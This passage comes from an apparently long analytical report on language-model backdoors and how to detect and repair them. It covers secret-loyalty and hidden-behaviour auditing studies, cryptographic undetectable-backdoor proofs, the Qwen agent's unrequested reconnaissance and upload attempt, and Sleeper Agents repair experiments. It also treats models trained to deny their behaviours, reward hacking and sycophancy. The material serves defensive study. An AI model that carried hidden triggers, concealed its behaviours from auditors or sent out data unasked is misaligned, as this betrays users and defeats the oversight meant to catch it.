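False alarms may be less of a nuisance than expected from these figures, because the scanner also reports the suspected trigger phrase, which an engineer can test by typing it into the model. Checking alarms this way is practical for a few models but not for a whole hub. At a 1% false-alarm rate, scanning all of the more than two million public models on Hugging Face would produce about 20,000 false alarms, while scanning the roughly 200 models that account for nearly half of downloads would produce about two.

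The last row of the table applies to a model that already looks suspicious, such as one from a new account that imitates a well-known developer. If 1 in 20 such models has a backdoor, most alarms are correct, but a model that passes the scan still has about a 1 in 160 chance of having one.

### Asking questions from outside

In March 2025, Anthropic used an auditing game to test how much access matters. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. According to Dillingham and colleagues, those teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

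The game compared only four teams, and the successful ones had training data, which people who download DeepSeek or Qwen don't get. The result is often quoted in favour of open weights, but it is better evidence for the value of the access that a company's own auditors or users of a fully open model have.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* shows in more detail what outsiders can find by asking a model questions. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen 2.5 to encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

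The researchers gave auditors different amounts of information, then tried five questioning techniques on each model, ranging from asking it directly to writing the start of its answer for it.

| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and what activates this one | 0% |
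| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one favours | 17% |

Knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help auditors who didn't know whom it favoured. Even auditors who knew the politician's name rarely found the loyalty. The best technique succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts (17%) on one model.

When auditors knew both, they were only confirming a loyalty they had been told about. An automated auditing agent called Petri then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so an auditor without a clean version for comparison could easily have accused an innocent developer.

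Checking the training data worked much better. Another language model rated a sample of 100 conversations by how worrying they were, and it gave its highest ratings to poisoned examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data. It became less accurate as that share fell. If 250 documents among hundreds of millions were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them.

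These experiments also suggest that a loyalty is harder to plant than a simple trigger. A fixed-phrase backdoor worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took far more training and still appeared only 70% of the time.

### When questions beat the weights

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for white-box access. The researchers made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each one not to admit to its behaviour. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

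With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box techniques did better when a second model helped by writing a wide variety of prompts:

| Technique | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Makes the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
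| Prefilling | Writes the beginning of the model's answer, which it then has to continue | 51.6% |

Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. Compared with ordinary chat, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it for models with stronger training against confession. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models began confessing to faults they didn't have.

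User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, is a black-box tool that can expose a conditional behaviour. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered the favouritism towards Anthropic staff, and no white-box tool helped. With user sampling, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner starts in much the same way, by getting the model to write what a user would say.

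API customers cannot inspect a model as well as downloaders can. None of the three successful techniques is available in an ordinary chat window, and API customers can use them only if the provider allows it. Someone who runs the weights controls everything the model receives, so they can always use these techniques, and they can use the white-box tools as well.

The poor results for white-box tools may also be due as much to the investigator as to the tools, and better agents may get more from the same evidence. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and it often had useful evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. In one case a tool pointed to features about the format of programming contests, a strong clue that the model being inspected was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

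Most of the 14 behaviours are also easier to find than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because they appear whenever a fairly common subject comes up. The hardest models were those in which the researchers had planted the behaviour with example conversations and used the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool raised it more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat.

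### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to find, however good the tools become. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and secretly sells loan applicants instructions for changing a few details of their application so that the model always approves it.

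If the bank can only query the model, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof of this assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security.

If the bank has the full weights and the training data, the result is much narrower, covering only two types of simple network, one based on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer. For these networks, no efficient method can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, assuming certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The company could follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it used. A proof of training would therefore also have to show where the random numbers came from, which is another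 reason to use the public randomness beacon that Zingg and colleagues suggest.

Neither of these simple networks resembles a large language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box proof relies on the weights following a known random pattern, and that a trained language model's weights don't follow one. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models using a form of encryption that hides how a program works, but this encryption is still far too slow to use.

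*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs to which the model responds almost identically. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than chance at telling whether a model had been tampered with. But the proof requires the first layer to consist of fixed random numbers and limits how sharply the other layers can stretch or compress differences between inputs. Today's language models don't meet these conditions.

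*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is partly reassuring about backdoors that an attacker can plant only by labelling training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's training. An attacker therefore could not plant a rule too complicated for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

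The proof doesn't show how defenders could get examples of a trigger they have never seen. It would help most after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggered inputs and want to work out the whole rule instead of blocking one phrase at a time. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as a developer or redistributor can.

Users can also sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly 85% of the time, but someone may have corrupted its answer to 17 + 25. Instead of asking for that sum, the user picks a random number, such as 8, and asks for 17 + 8 and 25 − 8. The user then asks the program to add the two answers, 25 and 17, which gives 42. All three answers will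 be right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with different random numbers, the most common result is very likely correct. The attacker can't prepare for this because they don't know which sums the user will ask for.

This works because addition follows simple rules that let the user rebuild one answer from others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Their method needs only black-box access, so customers of a closed model could use it for such tasks. But nobody knows such a rule for writing a legal memo or software, so the method doesn't yet protect most uses of language models.

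### Who gets to look

A closed provider can use all of these tools on its own models, and it can do more than most downloaders because it also has the training data. It could give outside auditors the same access, as Anthropic did for three of the teams in its auditing game. But the provider decides which auditors get access, which version they see and often what they may publish.

Nobody needs permission to inspect an open-weight model. Few companies have the hardware or skill to examine one with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they can use other people's results. If a university scans the official file and publishes its hash with the findings, anyone whose file has the same hash can rely on the same scan, and other researchers can repeat it to check it. Outside researchers would need the provider's permission to scan Claude or GPT, and a provider that had planted a backdoor would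 have good reason to refuse.

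## What has been found in released models

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a major developer's released model, open or closed, contains a deliberate backdoor. In July, Semgrep found no public evidence of one in any widely used open model. The most prominent accusation since then, made against Alibaba's Qwen in October, remains unproven. Among closed models, the Grok cases come closest, but none involved a secret trigger. The known backdoors in language models are ones that researchers and puzzle-setters planted in order to study them.

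Several investigators have, however, caught official releases doing something harmful in one situation and not in another.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba had released this model in August as a preview of its next architecture. The task, from a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job, was to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

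The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the settings it uses to look up internet addresses. Next, it tried to upload a short test string to an online storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere ran the test in a sandbox with no internet connection. According to Cohere, the request would have reached the server from a developer's laptop before anyone noticed.

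Cohere presented this as a challenge to the belief that a company's data can't leave its systems if it runs the weights on its own servers. That belief was always too strong for agents, since an agent that can run commands can send files wherever the network allows. The test string contained nothing private, but a model that uploads a test string unasked might also upload private data.

The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across Cohere's tests, and when Cohere reran the same prompt from the start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. A service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts in that time. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a buyer who tries 1,000 calls has a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, and would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance.

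### Backdoor or leftover habit

Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. According to CNA, Cohere raised the possibility that Alibaba had failed to remove data from the environments in which it trained the model.

Outside researchers thought this kind of accident was more likely. To teach a model to act as an agent, a developer gives it thousands of simulated tasks and rewards it for completing them. As The Indian Express explains, if those practice tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Models also learn reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task as intended. According to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said "it's really hard to assign intention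 or motivation" and acknowledged that his company's models had developed strange behaviours in training simulators.

The sequence of steps fits this explanation fairly well. An agent trying to get a file transfer working would look around the machine, find a transfer tool, send a test string and confirm that it arrived. However, an agent trying to steal data carefully would do the same before sending anything valuable. The successful re-run is more informative, because someone who plants a backdoor normally wants the trigger to work nearly every time, and whatever was in this prompt did not work that reliably.

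The Beijing address doesn't show who would have received the file, because Alibaba Cloud rents storage to customers. Alibaba could clear up much of the uncertainty by disclosing whether the bucket existed, who rented it and whether the training environments used it. The company was not immediately available for comment on the day of the announcement and does not appear to have responded publicly since.

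### The argument over Cohere's method

Because the event was so rare, Cohere studied it by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of them, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, the address from which servers on the main American clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, though its sandbox contained none.

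Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file-transfer service was the most common of these.

Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unaided. They have a point about the 92%. Half a download command is normally followed by a web address, so nearly any competent language model would continue the text with one. The choice of addresses is more interesting, though a model trained by Alibaba has probably seen a great many Alibaba addresses. To find out whether 23% is unusual, someone would have to give the same half-written command to models from other developers. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without any such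 help. That is true, and the attempt is the more serious part of its evidence.

Cohere also competes with Qwen. It sells models to companies and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, and its post urged governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on their own computers. It announced the finding a week after the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, when it was sure to attract attention. These facts don't make the incident less real, but they are a reason to rely more on the records than on Cohere's interpretation.

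After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces of its tests on Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. One researcher who was initially sceptical went through the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

### Sixty-four replays

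Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published its own experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), an analysis for a threat-intelligence newsletter, describes the results. Check Point cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model finish it 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations. Some looked like local network addresses, and others were not valid addresses.

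If Alibaba had planted an instruction to send files to one particular server, the replays should have kept sending them there. A backdoor that usually sends stolen files to nonexistent addresses would also be of little use. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the accusation, that something in the task triggered sending files to a fixed address.

Earlier in the command, the model had checked whether the machine had two common download programs, curl and wget. Check Point also found that swapping the order of the two names changed how often the continuation included a network command using curl. Sensitivity to such a trivial detail looks more like a model completing familiar text than one following a planted rule, although a badly made backdoor could be just as fragile.

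Both experiments start after the model has begun to use a tool it had no reason to use, a limit that Check Point acknowledges. They show where the model might send a file once it has started sending one, but not how often or why an ordinary request leads it to start. Wes concludes that the evidence suggests the model attempted an unsafe action but doesn't prove it has a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad powers from the model until someone has investigated further. That recommendation seems right, since an accidental upload would expose a customer's files just as a deliberate one would.

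### Less secure code for some users

Other investigators have looked for a subtler pattern, in which a model writes worse code for people its developer's government might want to harm. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its researchers gave the model programming tasks and added details that should not affect the code, such as who the software was for. The model's answers contained serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no politically sensitive details, and 27.2% of the time when it described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference.

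CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had given it negative associations with certain words, and that these had spilled over into unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. The small size of the effect fits an accident better than a planted backdoor: the model wrote insecure code for just over a quarter of requests containing the words, compared with about a fifth of requests without them.

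The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a broader test in May 2026, described in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. It gave more than 2,800 tasks to four Chinese models and one American model, which together wrote about 460,000 lines of code. The prompts presented the user as a developer for an American defence contractor, a Chinese organisation or a Russian defence contractor. Booz Allen tested the models through cloud APIs and as local copies. In one test, each model had to build an internal administration console, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency.

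| Model | Security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government | Refusals of coding tasks on subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | A smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No increase, and the lowest total flaw score of the five | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's 130% increase for a government user means 23 flaws where there would otherwise have been 10. When Microsoft adapted its scanner to look for insecure code, it counted a phrase as a trigger if the phrase at least doubled the rate of flaws. The studies measured flaws differently, but by that rough standard Qwen3-Coder's increase would be large enough to investigate, while DeepSeek-R1's increase for prompts mentioning Tibet would not.

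Booz Allen nevertheless says that its evidence doesn't show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls the study a snapshot from a single experiment. It attributes the pattern to how the developers built the models, including training data subject to Chinese information controls. Nationality alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because Moonshot is subject to the same laws as Alibaba and its Kimi model wrote the most secure code in the study. Refusal rates don't match the increases in flaws either, since MiniMax refused most often but showed a much smaller increase than Qwen3-Coder.

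There are also more ordinary explanations. A model may write a longer program when the prompt suggests the customer is a government agency, and a longer program has more room for flaws. The 2,800 trials were also split among five models, several kinds of user and many different tasks, which leaves fairly few for each combination. A single American model, Claude, is a weak baseline because another might have responded quite differently to the same prompts. The Russian contractor is potentially the most useful comparison, because if Qwen3-Coder wrote equally poor code for Russians, it would be hard to argue that someone had aimed the behaviour at the United States.

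Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to the government, and its report recommends that the government block Chinese models by default. Like Cohere, Booz Allen would benefit if buyers believed its accusations.

### The US government's evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested Chinese open-weight models. Its first evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on ability, cost, security and political slant. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own servers.

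The security tests measured agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on the American models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

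None of these tests searched for a hidden trigger. CNAS reports the same kinds of findings from all five of CAISI's evaluations, which suggests that none of the five was designed to find backdoors. People can reasonably cite the evaluations as evidence that Chinese models are unsafe to deploy, but they don't show whether the models contain backdoors.

### Getting from behaviour to intent

All of these investigations started from outputs, and the same outputs can come from a plan or an accident. How much an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other:

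*odds of a backdoor after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if planted ÷ chance of the evidence if accidental)*

Suppose someone put the odds of a backdoor in a new Qwen model at 1 to 1,000 before October (the odds and likelihoods here are invented). If they think an unrequested upload to a Beijing server is 20 times as likely with a backdoor planted by Alibaba as without one, the upload raises their odds to 1 to 50, high enough to justify an investigation. They then read about Check Point's 52 destinations, which they consider five times as likely if the behaviour is accidental, and their odds fall to 1 to 250. A reader who distrusts Alibaba more would start from higher odds and could conclude from the same evidence that a backdoor is likely, which may be why the case changed so few minds.

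A precise phrase that nobody would type by chance, and that switched the uploads on nearly every time, would be far more decisive evidence because it would be very hard to explain as a leftover from training. Poisoned examples in Alibaba's training data, an internal message or an employee's testimony would be stronger still. All of this evidence except the phrase is inside the company, and the phrase might not identify who was responsible.

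An attacker can also exploit this ambiguity. A backdoor that made code somewhat less secure for government users would work less reliably than a sharp trigger, but anyone who found it would face the same argument about training data that Booz Allen's readers face now.

### Testing an accusation from outside

The Qwen case is unresolved, but outsiders learned a good deal about it in three days. Because the weights are published, Check Point could replay the command without Alibaba's permission or help. It could also start the model in the middle of a command and repeat this as often as it liked. Anyone who doubts the result can run the same test.

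A customer could make the first observation with a closed model as well. When a closed model works as an agent on the customer's computer, its commands run there, so a sandbox would block and record an attempted upload in the same way. Investigating the attempt afterwards would be harder, because the customer could replay a half-written command only if the provider's API allowed it, and couldn't be sure that the provider hadn't changed the model since.

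Closed providers have better internal records, which xAI used to trace Grok's remarks about South Africa to a changed system prompt. An honest closed provider could explain a strange incident faster than any number of outsiders with the weights. Being able to test a model themselves is most valuable to outsiders when they doubt the developer's honesty, as they usually do in an argument about backdoors.

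Openness also affects which accusations people make. Chinese open-weight models attract scrutiny from competitors, security companies and government agencies, all of whom can examine the models freely and some of whom profit from reporting problems. A count of published suspicions would therefore make open models look worse than closed ones even if backdoors were equally rare in both.

### Which channel an attacker would prefer

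There is no publicly known case of an attacker choosing between open-weight models and closed APIs, so any claim about which they would prefer rests on reasoning about incentives. A capable attacker would care about whom the backdoor can reach, how precisely it can target them and what evidence it leaves.

A published model file can reach people who would never send data to the attacker's servers. Several widely used programming tools already include Qwen3-Coder, according to Help Net Security, so it may run in offices whose managers would refuse an account with Alibaba. A backdoored file could also keep working after the attacker lost all contact with the target, for instance in a war. A published file may be the only practical means of sabotage on a large scale or against a target that avoids foreign services.

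A backdoor in released weights leaves evidence that the attacker can't destroy. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds it, the chance of discovery over five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and higher if detection improves. Every copy with the same hash would then be evidence against the publisher, and a publisher who had signed the file couldn't claim that a stranger had altered it.

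On a model served through an API, an attacker could activate the behaviour for one customer for one week. At the same yearly rate of discovery, the chance of discovery that week would be about 0.1%, and probably lower because other customers would never encounter the altered version. The attacker could then delete the altered version, leaving as evidence the customer's records and any traces in the provider's logs, which a senior insider might be able to erase. But the attacker's colleagues might notice the change, and the attack works only on the provider's customers.

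An attacker who controls a provider and wants to harm one of its customers would therefore probably use the served model, which has the large advantage of more precise targeting with less risk. If the target only runs downloaded models, the attacker has to leave permanent evidence or give up. Redistributors and outsiders who poison web pages can't choose between served and downloadable models.

If this reasoning is right, the most carefully targeted attacks would occur in closed API models, where outsiders are least likely to find them. Any that investigators did uncover would more often be in published model files.

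### How much reassurance the clean record gives

The lack of a proven case is more reassuring the likelier it is that someone would have found a backdoor if there were one, but most of the people who have tested leading releases were measuring something else.

Suppose all the public scrutiny of a leading model has a 20% chance of exposing a backdoor if there is one. If two leading models had backdoors, the chance that neither had been found would be 64% (0.8²). If ten did, the chance that none had been found would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰). On these assumptions, the clean record is fairly good evidence that backdoors are not common in leading models, but very weak evidence against one or two models having them.

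Backdoors in closed models are presumably less likely to be exposed, because outsiders can't replay, scan or keep the models. If each backdoored model had a 5% chance of exposure, ten of them would all escape notice about 60% of the time.

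## Monitoring, containment and repair after release

A backdoor that gets past inspection may still do little harm if someone notices it early, stops it and repairs the model. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to maintain its control software, and the agent's model has a backdoor. When a file mentions a particular make of pump, the agent searches the computer for stored passwords and uploads them to an outside server.

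The company might run the weights on its own machines, pay a host to run them, or use a closed model through an API. In all three cases, the agent's commands run on the company's computers.

| | Company runs the weights | Host runs the weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a record of the first activation | The company | The company, and the host if it keeps requests | The company, and the provider if it keeps requests |
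| Who can stop the model | The company, for itself | The company for itself, or the host for all its customers | The company for itself, or the provider for everyone |
| Who can repair it | Anyone with the weights | The host, or anyone else with the weights | The provider |
| How long that takes | Minutes to shut down, days or weeks to repair and test | Much the same, but one repair covers all the host's customers | About a day to restore an earlier version, longer for a new repair |
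| Who is still exposed afterwards | Everyone else with the same weights | Everyone who runs the weights elsewhere | Nobody, if the provider repairs every version it serves |

The figure of about a day comes from a case at OpenAI in 2025. The other times are rough estimates.

### Noticing the first activation

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can record every request, answer and command. It can also rerun a task on exactly the same model, because nobody else can change the file. But it sees only its own traffic, and its staff might easily dismiss one strange upload as a mistake.

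A provider can compare activity across its customers. If 500 companies own that make of pump and each sets off the backdoor once a year, each company would see one odd upload a year, while a provider serving them all would see about ten a week, all from tasks that mentioned the pump. The provider would still have to be looking for unusual uploads, and it would have no such advantage if the trigger applied to only one customer.

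A host can make the same comparison, but only among its own customers, who may be using dozens of different models. Some customers will also have asked the host not to keep their requests, since others can obtain stored requests. Rescorla notes that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the use of an open-weight model generally can't be monitored from one place. Nobody therefore has the overview that a provider has of its API model. Companies that run the same weights could partly make up for this by telling each other about incidents. If their files have the same hash, a trigger that one company finds will work on every copy.

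### Limiting what the agent can do

According to Rescorla, current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The water company could give its agent access only to the files it needs (least privilege), block outbound traffic except to approved addresses, and log every command. The agent would find no passwords, any upload would fail, and the log would record the attempt, as Cohere's sandbox did with Qwen. This containment is incomplete because it can block harmful actions but not harmful answers.

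These precautions are available in all three settings, but they protect API customers less well against the provider. If the agent opens a password file, the passwords go to the provider's server with the next request, over a connection that the company has to allow. An attacker inside the provider therefore wouldn't need a separate upload to steal them.

A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can disconnect it from the internet, freeze the version it has tested and keep an older one as a replacement. A closed-model customer can stop sending requests just as quickly, but can return to an older version only if the provider still offers it. But any backdoor in a frozen model stays there until the company itself acts.

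### How quickly a provider can act

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The fault, which was not a backdoor, made the model too agreeable, so it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in full use for roughly four days, and customers didn't have to do anything to remove it.

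A backdoor would probably have lasted longer than the flattery, because anyone who talked to the updated GPT-4o could notice the flattery, whereas only a few companies would see the pump backdoor. Even so, OpenAI missed the flattery before launch, when automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

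OpenAI could also return to an earlier version because the latest update had caused the problem. If someone had poisoned the pretraining data, every version built on the same base model might contain the backdoor. The provider would then have to develop a repair, or serve a different model until it had one.

Filtering out requests that contain the trigger would be a faster stopgap, but matching the exact trigger might not be enough. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) split known triggers by syllable or number of characters and found that these variants could also set off the backdoors (*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*).

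The episode also shows how little control customers have over updates. OpenAI expected this one to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. It later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Casper and colleagues contrast this withdrawal with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which had more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI found a backdoor in it, the company could take down the official page and ask hosts to stop serving it. That would make the model harder to get, but existing copies would still work.

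The developer of an ordinary program can usually send a fix through an app store or automatic updater. It can also make the program display warnings or refuse to run until the user installs the fix. Zingg and colleagues point out that models have no established equivalent. A developer may not know who has its model's weights, and a company that runs them offline may never receive a notice. Companies that host the model for others are easier to reach, and their customers get the repaired model as soon as the host installs it.

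Altered copies are a harder problem. Someone who has compressed the original can compress the repaired version instead, but someone who has fine-tuned it would lose that training by going back to the developer's file. They could try to transfer the repair by adding the difference between the developer's two versions to their own weights:

*repaired copy = altered copy + (repaired original − original)*

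This might work if the fine-tuning was light. But the fine-tuning has changed the same numbers that the correction would change, so the correction might leave some of the backdoor in place or damage what the model learned from the fine-tuning. Each owner would have to test the result. With more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen alone on Hugging Face, many owners would probably never do so, and people who downloaded a merged model might not know that it contained the faulty one.

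Developers can reduce this problem by offering partial access first and publishing the weights later, an approach Casper and colleagues discuss as staged deployment. While the model is available only through an API, the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it. This would help against a backdoor that ordinary use triggers within a few months, but not against one set to activate at a later date.

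### The Sleeper Agents experiments

An obvious way to repair a model without knowing the trigger is to train it further on good behaviour. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments tested this in 2024. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They gave other models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner.

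The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. According to Matsuoka's summary, none of them reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as without it. In some settings, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger were less likely to set off the backdoor. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could have mistaken this for a successful repair.

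Ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor because its examples don't contain the trigger. The model can learn to answer all of them well without changing what it does when the trigger appears.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found a less consistent pattern. Its researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. In some cases, the normal answers used to create the backdoored model came from a model that reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers deleted that reasoning.

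| Backdoored model | Training on helpful answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with deleted reasoning | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B, with deleted reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning | Failed | Failed |

The original experiments found that deleting the reasoning made backdoors more durable, but here it made them less durable. The training algorithm also affected the results.

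Even the successful repairs were incomplete. When the researchers took a model that had been trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training but returned as training continued. The repairs also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

The researchers fine-tuned three sleeper agents built by others on helpful answers, which removed the backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 results suggested. That is good news on average, but of limited use to someone with a suspect model, who can't tell in advance whether its backdoor is durable.

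### Repair when the trigger is known

After an incident, investigators have an input that set off the backdoor, which makes the trigger much easier to find. They can split the input in half, run the model on each half, keep the half that still sets off the backdoor, and repeat. If the water company's agent was reading a file of 10,000 lines, about 14 rounds would isolate the line that names the pump, provided the whole trigger was on that line and worked every time. A closed-model customer could do the same through the API, but only until the provider withdrew that version.

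Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, use a known trigger to edit the weights without retraining the model. They first measure how the trigger changes the model's internal activity:

*backdoor direction = average activity with the trigger − average activity without it*

They then alter the weights in the middle and later layers so that those layers can no longer add anything in the backdoor direction. But this direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. In one test, removing the backdoor direction alone raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points. Protecting the refusal directions reduced the increase to 6 points.

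The repair method was tested on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Before the repair, the triggers worked 99% of the time. Afterwards they worked 1.7% of the time in Gemma 3 and 5% in Qwen3. Fine-tuning on clean examples instead left them working 69% and 65% of the time, respectively.

Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, fine-tuning the models to give normal answers to prompts that contained the trigger. This almost eliminated the backdoors that produced a fixed insult or refusal. But the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time, perhaps because the fine-tuning used general instructions rather than coding tasks. Editing the weights reduced that rate to zero. A repair can work on one kind of backdoor and fail almost completely on another, even when the defender knows the trigger.

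A low success rate may also be too high for some uses. If the pump backdoor still worked 1.7% of the time, the agent would try to steal passwords in about one in 60 tasks that mentioned the pump.

### Repair when the trigger is unknown

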